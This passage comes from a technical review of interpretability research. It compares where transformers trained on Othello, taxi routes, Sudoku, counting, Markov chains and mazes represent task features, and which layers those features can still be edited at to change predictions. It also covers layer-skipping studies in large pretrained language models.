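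These edits are strong evidence that the model uses the board. The last of the added vectors, at layer 8, goes straight to the unembedding, but it can't explain the result alone. Leaving normalisation aside, adding αv at layer 8 changes the logits by αUv, which is the same for every board. The moves that become legal when a disc changes colour depend on the discs around it, so a fixed change to the logits can't produce nearly error-free predictions across 1,000 different positions. Some of the blocks must therefore combine the edited square with the rest of the board.

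The edits don't show which blocks do this. As a rough approximation, suppose that reading the edited board instead of the true one makes block m change the logits by rₘ, and that these changes simply add up. Leaving out the direct path to the unembedding, an edit at every layer then has the effect

r₂ + r₃ + … + r₈.

The total is the same whether one block contributes everything or all seven contribute a little. An edit at layer n alone has the effect

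rₙ₊₁ + … + r₈,

provided that later blocks don't undo it. The difference between the effects at layers n and n + 1 is then the contribution of block n + 1, which is why single-layer edits can locate the use of a feature.

Nanda and colleagues also varied which layers they edited, and found that the predictions changed properly only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later blocks may still read older board information left in the residual stream, or may compensate for the edit.

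A single-layer edit can nevertheless work. In the earlier write-up, Nanda reversed the component of the stream along one probe direction u, of length 1, after layer 5 (layer 4, counting from 0):

z′ = z − 2(z·u)u.

The predicted moves changed as the rules required, although further attempts needed tuning and did not always succeed. Nanda calls this the weakest part of the investigation because it consists of case studies. These case studies support the finding that edits work in the middle layers, but provide no evidence about the last two.

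### Which comes first, the board or the moves?

If the model first computes the board and then derives the legal moves from it, the board should become readable at an earlier layer than the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found, for each position, the earliest layer where a linear probe reads all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer where the unembedding ranks all the legal moves above all the illegal ones.

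In the first half of the game, the results mostly fit the expected order, with the board becoming correct at an earlier layer than the moves. In the first few moves, both sometimes become correct at the same layer, perhaps because the model has memorised the small number of openings. But from about move 30, the moves are sometimes correct before the board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. In some positions, the probe doesn't read the whole board correctly at any layer.

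Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is a strict test. If errors on different squares were independent, the accuracies that Hazineh and colleagues report would imply a perfect board in only a third of positions at layer 4 and in 73 per cent at layer 6. The test may therefore suggest that the model computes the board at a later layer than it really does. Nanda and colleagues checked this with two looser criteria. One required only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, which allows six mistakes, and the other required only the squares that make each legal move playable. Late in the game, the model still often computed the moves before the board under both criteria, so the strictness of the test does not fully explain this order.

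Another problem is that the moves become easier to guess. Suppose that four squares are empty and three of them are legal moves. A model that ranks the empty squares first, in random order, will put the three legal moves on top one time in four. A probe can already tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy after the attention heads in block 1, before that block's MLP. Nanda and colleagues suggest that late in the game the model may combine emptiness with other simple features, such as whether the player's own discs surround a square. It would help to know how often a ranking based on emptiness alone passes their test for the moves.

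The two steps seem to overlap even in earlier layers. At layer 4, where the linear probe still misclassifies about one square per board, the unembedding already ranks a legal move first in 92 per cent of cases. Both readings then improve together. By layer 6 the top-ranked move is illegal only 1.5 per cent of the time, and the last two blocks reduce this to 0.1 per cent. On this measure those blocks add little, which fits the weak effect of late edits. But the measure covers only the top-ranked move, and the last blocks may do more to separate the other legal moves from the illegal ones.

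### Does the model stop using the board late in the game?

Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked less well later in the game, and suggested that the model might then rely only on surface statistics. If so, editing its internal board late in the game should have no effect. But when Nanda and colleagues tested 1,000 positions after move 30, flipping a disc at every layer reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. This is a 94 per cent reduction, compared with 96 per cent in their main test. So the model does not rely only on surface statistics in the second half of the game, although the average could hide a weaker effect in the last few moves.

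The model may also use simpler cues. Nanda and colleagues propose that it has several circuits for finding legal moves, only some of which use the board. Alternatively, early layers may make a rough prediction from simple cues, and later layers may refine it using the board. Either account would explain why the moves can become readable first while edits to the board still work.

It is unclear why single-layer edits weaken as the game goes on while all-layer edits do not. The cosine measure may be responsible. Or later blocks may override a single edit more easily in a longer game, because more earlier positions hold unedited information. Nanda and colleagues also report that the probes become less accurate towards the end of the game, so an edit that relies on them may be less precise. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

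### Changing the game instead of the board

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers of the same size as Othello-GPT on mixtures of two games. In one mixture, both games follow the standard rules, but the second game, called Iago, has a scrambled vocabulary. The token for C4 in standard Othello might stand for G7 in Iago. The model has to track the same kind of board in both games, but from different symbols.

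The probe directions for the two games look unrelated at first, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. After the best possible rotation of one set onto the other, the similarity is 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned by the same method. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation Ω, shared across all layers and positions, to the activations themselves, using pairs of games that were identical except for their tokens. To test it, they gave the model a standard game, replaced z with Ωz at one layer, and checked whether the model predicted the right tokens for Iago.

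They scored the predictions with

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖R),

where P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the model's prediction and R gives every move the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the first. A perfect prediction scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Without the rotation the score was −2.9, because the model confidently predicted tokens for the wrong game. Rotating the stream at any one of layers 1 to 7 brought the score close to 1. At layer 8, the score was high for the first prediction and then fell as the game went on.

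Chawla and colleagues explain that when the rotation is applied at any layer up to 7, at least one block remains to process the rotated vector as if it came from an Iago game, but after layer 8 the rotation can only relabel a finished output. They argue that relabelling is enough at the start, when the prediction is little more than a translation of tokens, but that later vectors contain more structure computed in the standard game's terms, which a final rotation can't correct. They add that a rotation fitted to all layers together may fit layer 8 less well, because later layers are more specialised.

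The second reason seems more important. The unembedding's only input is the vector at layer 8, so if Ω turned that vector into the one that the matching Iago game produces, the prediction would have to be right. Since the score falls as the game goes on, Ω must become less accurate at layer 8. At earlier layers, the remaining blocks may tolerate a similar inaccuracy. Fitting a separate rotation to layer 8 would show how much of the fall comes from sharing one Ω across all layers.

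The rotation's success at layer 7 is consistent with the failure of square edits there. The rotation converts the whole vector, including any work the model has already done towards choosing its moves, while an edit to one square leaves that work unchanged. The rotation can therefore produce the right Iago moves even if block 8 never uses the board state.

Another experiment by Chawla and colleagues is closer to the one by Hazineh and colleagues. In it, Chawla and colleagues trained a model on standard Othello and NoMidFlip, a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost enclosed discs in a line. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the model has to estimate which game a sequence comes from. At layers 1 to 4, a linear probe for this estimate is no more accurate than a baseline given only the moves, but at layers 5 to 8 it is about 90 per cent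 accurate.

Chawla and colleagues then added a vector pointing from standard Othello towards NoMidFlip, at one layer at a time. At layer 5, the edit shifted the predictions towards moves that are legal in NoMidFlip, but at layers 1 to 4 and 6 to 8 it had little effect. The identity of the game is thus a second feature that a probe can read up to the last layer, but editing it at a single layer is useful only in the middle of the network. This is the best independent support for late inertness in a model of this kind, although the feature is not the board itself. They trained each model only once and, as in the original experiment, did not compare the failed edits at layers 6 to 8 with an edit of similar size that works there.

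The edit doesn't always work in the middle layers. In a third variant, DelFlank, moves remove enclosed discs instead of flipping them, and a player can move next to any disc of their own colour. In a model trained on DelFlank and standard Othello, the corresponding edit had a strong effect at layers 2 and 3 and essentially none at layer 5. Chawla and colleagues point out that random DelFlank games almost never remain legal in standard Othello beyond about 12 moves. They conclude that when a longer sequence is still legal in standard Othello, the model identifies the game as standard Othello in its early layers. Where an edit works therefore seems to depend on where the model makes the relevant decision, which can differ between models with the same number of layers.

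Chawla and colleagues changed all eight layers at once when they edited individual squares, and they left single-layer tests for later work. Their paper therefore doesn't replicate the layer-by-layer result for the board.

### One middle stage, or many layers that write and read?

Hazineh and colleagues describe a model that finalises the board in its middle layers and then uses it. Nanda similarly describes many early circuits that compute the board and many late circuits that use it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, by three of the researchers behind the original Othello-GPT, describes a less orderly process. It compares the residual stream to scratch paper, with many layers adding to the board and many layers reading what is already there, either to fill in more of the board or to predict moves.

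The main difference is whether the model must finish computing the board before using it. With a single middle stage, one or two blocks just after that stage would account for most of an edit's effect, so the contributions rₘ in the sums above would be concentrated in those blocks. Single-layer edits would work up to that point and then fail abruptly. If many blocks read the board, the contributions would be spread across them, and edits at later layers would have gradually less effect because fewer of those blocks remain.

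Most of the evidence about formation favours the gradual account. The model represents empty squares within the first block, while its representation of ownership keeps improving until layer 6. The moves also become readable while the representation of the board is still improving. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) add some weak support in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features with only a few active at a time, to look for features that mark discs no later move can flip. They found most of these features in layers 2 to 4 but did not edit them, and the results varied between autoencoder training runs.

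The evidence about use is more mixed. The need to edit several layers fits the gradual account, but the sharp difference between layer 5 and layer 6 in the NoMidFlip experiment looks more like a single stage. A combination is plausible for the board. The model may write and read it throughout the first six or so layers and make little use of it after that. Testing this would require measuring the effect at each layer on the legality of the predicted moves. Without such figures, the gradual account is hard to refute, because it doesn't specify how much each layer should contribute.

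*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* also offers a reason why single-layer edits are weaker. The experimenters changed only the vector at the last position, so later blocks could still retrieve unedited information from all the other positions. Editing every position at one layer might work much better.

This can't explain a failure at layer 8, because no attention follows it and the prediction depends only on the last position. The same paper mentions that editing just one layer in the original experiment still had some effect. That layer should be layer 8, since Li and colleagues always continued their edits to the final layer. If so, some kinds of edit may have an effect at the last layer, although the effect was much weaker than that of editing five layers.

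## Do transformers trained on other synthetic tasks show the same pattern?

Othello-GPT has eight layers, so its last two layers are also its last quarter. Results from Othello-GPT therefore can't show whether edits stop working at a certain distance from the output or at a certain fraction of the depth, or how much of the pattern comes from the rules of Othello. Several groups have since edited task features in transformers trained on taxi rides, Sudoku, counting, random processes and mazes. In most of these models, edits work best within a range of layers, but the location of that range varies widely, and in the Sudoku model edits keep most of their effect almost to the end of the network.

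### Moving a taxi on its internal map

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained TaxiGPT, a group of transformers, to predict the next turn of a taxi in Manhattan. The input lists the origin, the destination and the turns so far, but not the taxi's current intersection, so its position is a hidden state. The most accurate model learned from random walks through the street network. It has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, and 99 per cent of its turns are legal. Vafa and colleagues still concluded from its errors that it had not recovered the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined its activations and found an accurate map that the model sometimes fails to use properly.

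They represent each intersection v by a difference-in-means direction,

u_v = c_v − c̄,

where c_v is the average activation when the taxi is at v and c̄ is the average over all positions. To read the taxi's position, they look for the closest c_v. This works best at layer 18, where it identifies the right one of about 4,500 intersections 99.7 per cent of the time on new rides. A linear probe reaches 98.1 per cent. The probe stays accurate in deeper layers, while the averages become less reliable there.

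To test whether the model uses this position, Beckmann and colleagues move the taxi on the internal map without changing the input. They choose a destination D and two intersections, X and T, which are each one move from D but need different moves to reach it. After the taxi has driven to X, they make a single edit to the vector at the last token:

z′ = z + αu_T − βu_X.

The edit removes the feature for X and adds the feature for T. If the model uses the edited position, it should now choose the move that leads from T to D.

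In 200 such scenes, the edit worked best at layer 11, where the model made the expected move 93 per cent of the time. The model never made that move without the edit, and made it in 8 per cent of scenes when the edit used the features of random intersections. The layer and strength of the edit were tuned on the same scenes, so 93 per cent is probably a little too high. Across all eligible scenes, the average success rate was between 82 and 87 per cent in the three models trained on random walks.

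The edit worked better when it was larger than the natural difference between the two intersections. It succeeded in 76.5 per cent of scenes with α = β = 1 and in 93 per cent at 1.5. Later blocks may partly restore the old position, because the edit changes only the last token and the model computes the current position from those stored at earlier tokens. When Beckmann and colleagues erased those stored positions on rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent.

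Edits along the linear probe's directions succeeded in at most 59 per cent of scenes at any layer tested. Edit strength may explain part of the gap between these edits and the difference-in-means edits. The researchers chose the strength of the difference-in-means edit from a grid of 25 combinations, but scaled the probe directions to the size of the residual stream.

A comparison in a 12-layer model trained on shortest paths suggests that strength is not the whole explanation. The comparison includes a third method, whitened means, which adjusts the averages for how the activations vary.

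| Direction | Positions read correctly | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 92.3% | 20.5% |
| Difference in means | 53.9% | 35.5% |
| Whitened means | 69.6% | 4.5% |
| No edit | – | 2.5% |

The best direction for reading the position is different from the best one for steering the model. In Othello-GPT, the failed late edits to the board relied on probes, so a different direction might have worked there.

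### Why does the best edit come before the best reading?

The edit works best seven layers before the position is easiest to read, at layer 18, because by then the model has already begun to turn the position into moves. Beckmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to the average activation for each intersection and checked whether it separated legal from illegal moves. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly included moves and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.94 at layer 18 and 0.99 at layer 24. At layer 31, the lens recovered the complete set of legal moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections. The model therefore starts using the position before it has finished working it out, as Othello-GPT does.

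The test also requires the model to work out a new direction of travel. TaxiGPT stores the direction from the taxi to its destination in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sort rides into 16 groups by this direction, θ_b, average the activations in each group to get μ_b, and combine the averages into two axes:

Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b.

The angle of the activations in this plane gives the direction to the destination with a median error of 18 degrees at layer 16. When the researchers set the angle at layer 15, the taxi's route differed from the chosen direction by a median of 18 degrees, compared with 90 degrees expected by chance.

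Moving the taxi from X to T on the internal map changes the direction to the destination. Later layers can still update the model's representation of that direction after an edit at layer 11, but with an edit at layer 18, the model would probably combine the new position with the old direction. Beckmann and colleagues don't propose this explanation, but it fits all five models they compared.

| Training data | Blocks | Width | Reading the position | Moving the taxi | Steering the compass |
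|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 48 | 1,600 | 18 | 11 | 15 |
| Random walks | 48 | 384 | 40 | 31 | 43 |
| Random walks, second training objective | 48 | 384 | 36 | 27 | 37 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 48 | 1,600 | 43 | 46 | 47 |
| Shortest paths | 12 | 768 | 6 | 10 | 12 |

The last three columns give the best layer for each test. The second objective trains the model to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state. In every model, moving the taxi works best at an earlier layer than steering the compass. If the explanation is right, the best editing layer depends partly on what else the model must compute for the test. The best layer might be later for a test that required only a legal move from T.

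The position still matters at layer 18. Beckmann and colleagues removed the interference from other intersections at that layer on rides where the model was about to make an illegal move. This eliminated between 63 and 90 per cent of the probability of an illegal move, depending on the type of error. In a related test, random edits of the same size removed at most 9 per cent. However, 30 blocks follow layer 18, so this result is little evidence about whether the position stops mattering in late layers. The researchers plot the success of the taxi edit at other layers but give no numbers for the last ones.

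### How far does the middle move?

The three models trained on random walks all have 48 layers and learned from the same kind of data, but edits work best at different depths: 23 per cent of the way through the widest model, and 56 and 65 per cent of the way through the two narrower ones. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that a narrower residual stream forces the model to spread the computation over more layers. This is plausible, but the narrower models also have fewer attention heads and trained for six passes through the data instead of one. The best layer seems fairly stable between training runs. It was layer 31 in one of the narrower models and layer 33 in a copy the researchers trained themselves.

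The two models trained on shortest paths differ more. In both, the best layer to edit comes after the best layer to read, with only two blocks left. But the edit has a much weaker effect, raising average success from 6 to 32 per cent in the model trained on noisy shortest paths and from 4 to 27 per cent in the 12-layer model. The researchers could read the position reliably at only 17 and 13 per cent of intersections, so these models may not have a clear position to edit.

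Near the output, the average activation at an intersection probably also encodes the moves that the model usually favours there. Adding this average at a late layer could therefore change the prediction through the unembedding, even if no later block uses the taxi's position. Difference-in-means directions at late layers have this problem in general, because they pick up everything that correlates with the feature, including what the model has already computed towards its answer.

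The compass is the clearest example of a late edit that works. In the 12-layer model, steering it worked best at layer 12, where only the unembedding remains, with a median error of 26 degrees. The compass is close to the model's output, since each move is a direction and the test lets the model choose only among legal moves. Raising the scores of all northward moves is enough to send the taxi north, whereas changing the owner of an Othello disc has no such simple effect on move scores.

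### Sudoku: an edit that still works near the end

The transformer in Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, has eight layers, like Othello-GPT, but edits near its output have a large effect. It learned from step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles and completely solves 97.5 per cent of new ones. Each token places one digit in one cell of the nine-by-nine grid. A placement breaks the rules if the digit already appears in the same row, column or three-by-three box.

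The features in this model correspond to the rows, columns and boxes that the rules constrain, rather than to individual cells. Probes for the digit in each cell never exceed about 80 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether a digit is present in a given row, column or box are almost perfect from layer 4 to the last layer. The 80 per cent figure may therefore reflect the choice of labels, as with the black and white labels for discs in Othello.

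To test whether the model uses these features, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 puzzles at the point where the list of given digits ends. For each, they chose the model's preferred placement and edited the activations as if that digit were already in the cell's row, column and box. They used the narrow form of activation patching, with three probe directions u_S at once:

z′ = z + Σ_S ((z̃ − z)·u_S) u_S.

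Here z̃ comes from the next step of the same solution, after the model has placed the digit. If the edit succeeds, the score for placing that digit again should fall from its original average of 16.8.

| Row in the paper's results | Fall in the score | New top choice is valid on the original grid |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14.0 | 72% |
| L1 | 8.7 | 69% |
| L2 | 15.1 | 72% |
| L3 | 23.7 | 76% |
| L4 | 24.8 | 73% |
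| L5 | 22.1 | 65% |
| L6 | 21.8 | 60% |
| L7 | 19.2 | 61% |

The effect is largest in the middle of the network, but the last edit still has 78 per cent of the peak effect and changes the model's top choice in 99 per cent of cases.

The paper doesn't make clear where the last edit takes place. These results are labeled L0 to L7, while the text numbers the layers from 1 to 8. If L0 is the output of the first block, then L7 is the output of the last block, and the edit comes after the final MLP. The probes support this numbering, because the researchers fitted them to the output of each block. If L0 is instead the input to the first block, then L7 is the output of block 7, and all of block 8 can still process the edit. The text supports this numbering too, since it calls the peak at L4 "layer 4".

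The comparison with Othello-GPT holds under either numbering. The fall in the score at the output of block 7 is 21.8 under one and 19.2 under the other, while editing the board there in Othello-GPT had almost no effect. So a task feature can still affect the prediction near the output of an eight-layer transformer.

The difference may come from the rules of the two games. In Sudoku, a 5 in row 3 rules out placing another 5 anywhere in that row, regardless of what the other cells contain. A fixed vector can lower the scores of all those placements at once, so the unembedding can apply the rule without another block. The unembedding's structure seems suited to this. Its vectors for two placements that share a digit and a row have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, compared with close to zero for unrelated placements. If the placements also share a box, the similarity rises to 0.37. In Othello,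 no fixed vector can apply the rules this way, because the effect of one disc depends on the others.

The validity of the new top choices is consistent with this explanation. After an edit at L3, 76 per cent of them are valid on the original grid, but this falls to about 60 per cent at L6 and L7. A late edit still suppresses the old move, but the model more often replaces it with an illegal one. Finding a good replacement may require more computation than ruling out the original move.

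The edit at L0 changes the top choice in 99 per cent of cases, but this effect may not come from the features, which are not yet in their later form. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the probes from layers 1 to 3 to later layers, the probes failed, while those from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on one another's layers. The source vector z̃ follows the placement of the digit, so the edit may also carry over information about the placement token itself, which the model should not repeat. Comparing the edit with random directions of the same size would help show how much of the effect is specific to the features.

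### A rule-checking circuit in the last block

Kniazev and Fijalkow also studied how the Sudoku model makes its final choice. Attention heads in the middle layers lower the scores of digits that already appear in a particular part of the grid. For three such heads, the researchers replaced the output with its average over other puzzles. This raised the scores of illegal placements in the relevant rows, columns or box by 0.9 to 1.7 and slightly lowered them elsewhere.

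The final MLP then detects cells where only one digit is possible, which Sudoku players call naked singles. The researchers found 91 neurons that each respond to a naked single in one particular cell. When one of these neurons activates, it raises the scores of all nine digits in that cell by about the same amount. This makes the model choose that cell without changing which digit scores highest, and the right digit already scores highest in 98.8 per cent of cases.

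To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow used grids with two naked singles and replaced the activity of one cell's neurons with its average. The correct digit's score in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the correct digit's score in the other cell rose slightly. This suggests that the last block of this model does more than pass on an answer computed earlier.

However, this does not prove that the final MLP reads the features for rows, columns and boxes. By that point the stream also contains the scores that earlier heads wrote for each placement, and the MLP's neurons could use those to count the remaining candidates. Editing the row, column and box features just before the final MLP while keeping these scores fixed would distinguish the two possibilities.

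### Counting objects: the same information in two places

Huang and Chang's vision transformer shows a different way for a readable feature to have no effect. As the first section described, probes can read the number of objects from the final object patches, but patching these has no effect. The reverse is true in the middle layers. Unlike the other models in this section, this one started from a network trained on photographs, which the researchers then fine-tuned on synthetic images. Their full dataset has only 1,000 images, 100 for each count from one to ten.

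Patching works at different layers depending on what information the patch has to carry. In the early layers, copying an object into an empty part of the image raises the model's answer from 1 to 2, and copying an empty patch over an object lowers it from 2 to 1. This only shows that the model has not yet finished processing the objects. In the middle layers, copying a patch that contains the same object in both images can also change the answer, so the patch must by then contain information about the rest of the image.

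Tests on images with more objects show roughly where this range ends. In one case, the researchers copied two squares from an image with three objects into a version that contained only those two. The answer changed from 2 to 3 at layers 7 to 10 of 12 (6 to 9 in the paper, which counts from 0). In another, they copied a rectangle from an image with four objects into a version that contained only the rectangle. This raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 7 to 9, but the effect disappeared at layers 10 to 12.

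The model takes its answer from the CLS token alone, and no attention follows layer 12. Patching an object at that layer therefore cannot change the answer, while patching the whole CLS token must transfer it completely. The useful evidence comes from layers 10 and 11, where later blocks could still read the object patches but apparently make little use of them.

Patching the CLS token in the middle layers also has no effect, perhaps because attention is still writing new information into it, as Huang and Chang suggest. That would overwrite the patched count. If so, this edit comes too early to work, while the later edit to the object patches comes too late. A probe reads the count well in both cases, so its accuracy can't be used to predict which problem will occur.

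### Inferring which random process produced a sequence

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) studies a hidden state more abstract than the scenes in games and images, in this case which Markov chain generated a sequence. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. Each sequence is long, uses a vocabulary of six tokens, and comes from one of several chains. A six-layer transformer has to infer which chain from the tokens so far. This resembles the mixture of two Othello variants, where the model has to work out which game it is playing.

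The direction for each chain k, which they call a task vector, is again a difference in means:

θ_k = E[z | chain k] − E[z],

taken late in a long sequence. Before the model has seen enough tokens to be sure, its middle layers hold a mixture of these directions,

z ≈ μ + Σ_k β_kθ_k + ν_s,

where μ is the average activation, ν_s depends on the current token s, and the weights β_k sum to one. With three chains, these weights closely follow the correct probability of each chain given the tokens so far.

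Yan and colleagues then replaced the mixture weights with random ones. If the model uses the mixture, its predictions should match those of the chains mixed with the same random weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the mixture's fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the directions to the wrong chains, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20, so the improvement depends on using the right direction for each chain.

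They also trained models on three common chains and many rare ones, and removed parts of the activations at single layers. In the table, 100 per cent means the model loses everything it gained from seeing the earlier tokens. The figures are averages over layers 3 to 5 (numbered 2 to 4 in the paper, which counts from 0).

| Part removed | Loss on common chains | Loss on unfamiliar chains |
|---|---|---|
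| The directions of the common chains | 132% | 13% |
| A separate set of directions, learned from rare chains | 2% | 100% |
| Random directions | – | 3% |

Yan and colleagues report that this clean separation holds through the middle of the network but disappears in the last layers. This differs from finding that late edits have no effect, because an edit that stops being selective by affecting both kinds of sequence can still have a large effect on the prediction.

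In the middle layers, the chain and the current token contribute to the activations mostly separately, as in the equation above, but in the last layers their combination matters more. Of the variation that these two factors explain, the researchers found that the share that depends on their combination is 2 per cent at layer 3, 12.5 per cent at layer 4, 42 per cent at layer 5 and 51 per cent at layer 6. The model needs this combination to predict the next token, because each chain assigns different probabilities after each token. In a simpler task with biased dice, where the next roll does not depend on the current one, the share never exceeds 1.3 per cent.

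This comparison suggests why a late edit could fail even though the information is present. At layer 6, the chain and the current token together explain 99.5 per cent of the variation in the activations, but the direction that represents a particular chain now depends partly on the current token. An edit along the average direction for that chain may therefore be wrong for most individual tokens, while one designed for the current token might work. Nobody has tested this yet. Yan and colleagues leave open how the model converts the task representation in its last layers.

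### Mazes: evidence from the first layer only

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports features that form much earlier in the network than in the other tasks. Two six-layer transformers receive a list of connected squares, a start and a destination, and must produce the path from start to destination. In the first block, attention heads collect the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. The input lists the connections, so the model only has to join two tokens rather than apply any rules, which may explain why the features form so early.

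The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a feature for each connection, then switched these features on or off after the first block. In both models, switching a feature on could make the model use a path that did not exist in the maze. Switching features off was less effective. It failed completely in one model, but that model could not handle mazes with extra connections in the first place, so the test was not fair.

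These edits show that the model uses the connections, but not when it stops using them, because Spies and colleagues did not report edits at later layers. One of the models represents each connection with two features, a general one for the semicolon and one for the particular connection. The researchers suspect that earlier attempts to edit such a model with a linear probe failed because the probe's direction mixed the two.

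### Comparing the tasks

The table compares where each feature is easiest to read and where editing it works best. The effect sizes are not comparable because the studies measure different things, such as the top-ranked move, the score of one token or the loss. The results for the Othello board and the Othello variants come from the previous two sections.

| Task and feature | Blocks | Best reading layer | Best editing layer | Effect of late edits |
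|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello: board | 8 | 6 to 8 | Middle layers | Almost none at layers 7 and 8 |
| Othello and NoMidFlip: which game | 8 | 5 to 8 | 5 | Little at layers 6 to 8 |
| Taxi, random walks: position, wide model | 48 | 18 | 11 | No figures given |
| Taxi, random walks: position, narrow models | 48 | 36 and 40 | 27 and 31 | No figures given |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths: position | 48 | 43 | 46 | Modest, but strongest at layer 46 |
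| Taxi, shortest paths: position | 12 | 6 | 10 | Modest, but strongest at layer 10 |
| Taxi, shortest paths: direction to the goal | 12 | No figure given | 12 | Strong at layer 12 |
| Sudoku: digits in rows, columns and boxes | 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 or 5, depending on the numbering | Score falls by about 19 at the last layer edited |
| Counting: object patches | 12 | Final layers | Early and middle layers | None in the final layers |
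| Counting: CLS token | 12 | Middle layers onwards | Final layers | Strong, and guaranteed at layer 12 |
| Markov chains: which chain | 6 | 3 to 5, by fit to the task vectors | 3 to 5 | No longer selective in the last layers |
| Mazes: connections | 6 | 1, the only layer analysed | 1, the only layer edited | Not tested |

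## Does the pattern appear in pretrained language models?

Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text, so researchers have studied the role of depth in them without the labels that made the Othello experiments possible. In the broadest experiment, researchers skipped whole layers and found a change about halfway through the network that resembles the Othello result. In other experiments, they altered the activations at a single token, and in some of these, altering late layers had the largest effect.

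### Skipping whole layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. To skip block s, they replace its output with its input, so that the block adds nothing to the residual stream, and then run the later blocks as usual. Let cₙ = zₙ − zₙ₋₁ be the vector that block n normally adds, and c̄ₙ the vector that it adds after the skip. The influence of block s on block n is

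|cₙ − c̄ₙ| / |cₙ|,

which is 0 if block n adds the same vector either way. They also measure how much the skip changes the output probabilities. Most of their results come from 10 maths word problems. They take the largest value over all tokens and problems instead of the average, so that a layer that matters only occasionally still shows up.

In one version, they skip the block at every position and measure the effect everywhere, including on the prediction at the current token. In another, they skip it only up to a chosen position and measure the effect only on later tokens. Skipping the block can then affect the later predictions only through attention.

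In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a block in the first half greatly changes what later blocks add, while skipping one in the second half changes it little. The late blocks matter about as much as the early ones for predicting the current token. But except for a few layers at the very top, they have almost no influence on predictions at future tokens.

Several other measurements change at about the same depth. Each block adds less relative to the size of the residual stream, and the additions start to reinforce what is already there, whereas earlier ones partly cancel it. The logit lens predictions also begin to agree with the model's final top five tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information and the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token. They show most of the effects only as plots, so the depth of the change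 is clearer than its size.

The change is weaker in the Qwen 3 models, and the 32-billion-parameter version behaves differently. Until about layer 40, its layers hardly use what earlier layers computed at previous tokens. Then a single layer collects most of the information from those tokens.

The previous section left open whether such changes happen at a fixed fraction of the depth or a fixed distance from the output. Csordás and colleagues offer some evidence for a fixed fraction. They fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. However, they compared only one pair of models, and layers with similar activations may respond differently to edits.

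### Why skipping a layer differs from editing a feature

These results resemble those from Othello-GPT, where editing the board representation in late layers has almost no effect and the logit lens favours legal moves by the middle layers. But the interventions differ, because skipping a block removes that block's output, while editing the board representation changes the output of earlier blocks and tests whether later blocks use it.

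Csordás and colleagues found that skipping one late block barely affects the others. This suggests that late blocks don't depend on each other's output, but they could still be using features from the middle of the network. Suppose that the early blocks write some feature, and that every block in the second half reads it and makes its own small adjustment to the logits. Skipping one late block would barely affect the others, because none depends on another, but editing the feature at 60 per cent of the depth would still change the prediction through all the remaining blocks.

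Some of the drop in influence may also reflect the size of the change. The residual stream grows with depth, so skipping a late block removes a smaller share of the next block's input. The skip is not negligible, since it still changes the current prediction, but a fairer comparison would remove the same share of the stream at each depth.

### How the position of the change affects the result

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues replaced the vector of one token at one layer with an average vector, which erases what the model has stored there. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B a simple arithmetic question, erasing any token of the question changed the answer if done before about the middle layer, but had little effect in later layers. The result was less clear for a question that required combining two facts. The Qwen 3 models kept using the tokens until later layers.

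Nagar and Tan (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model with 28 layers, to choose the best tic-tac-toe move from a description of the board. They then made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the location of one of the opponent's pieces, which changed the best move. For each pair, they ran the model on one board and replaced the whole vector at the answer position with the vector from the other board.

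Without the patch, the model chose the other board's best move in 10 of the 100 pairs. Patching at layer 25 raised this to 66, while patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. The 66 is probably close to the maximum, because the model found the best move on only 72 of the boards before patching, so even a perfect transfer would give about 72.

The two results are compatible because they come from different positions, like the object patches and the CLS token in the counting model. Changing the tokens that state the information affects the output until attention has moved that information to the last position. After that, changing the last position affects the output.

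The architecture partly determines these profiles, as the table shows for two prompts that end in the same token.

| What the experimenter changes | Effect near the input | Effect near the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vectors at all the tokens that differ | Complete | None after the last block |
| Whole vector at the last position | None | Complete after the last block |
| One feature at the last position | Usually small, because later blocks restore it | Depends on whether the unembedding reads that direction |

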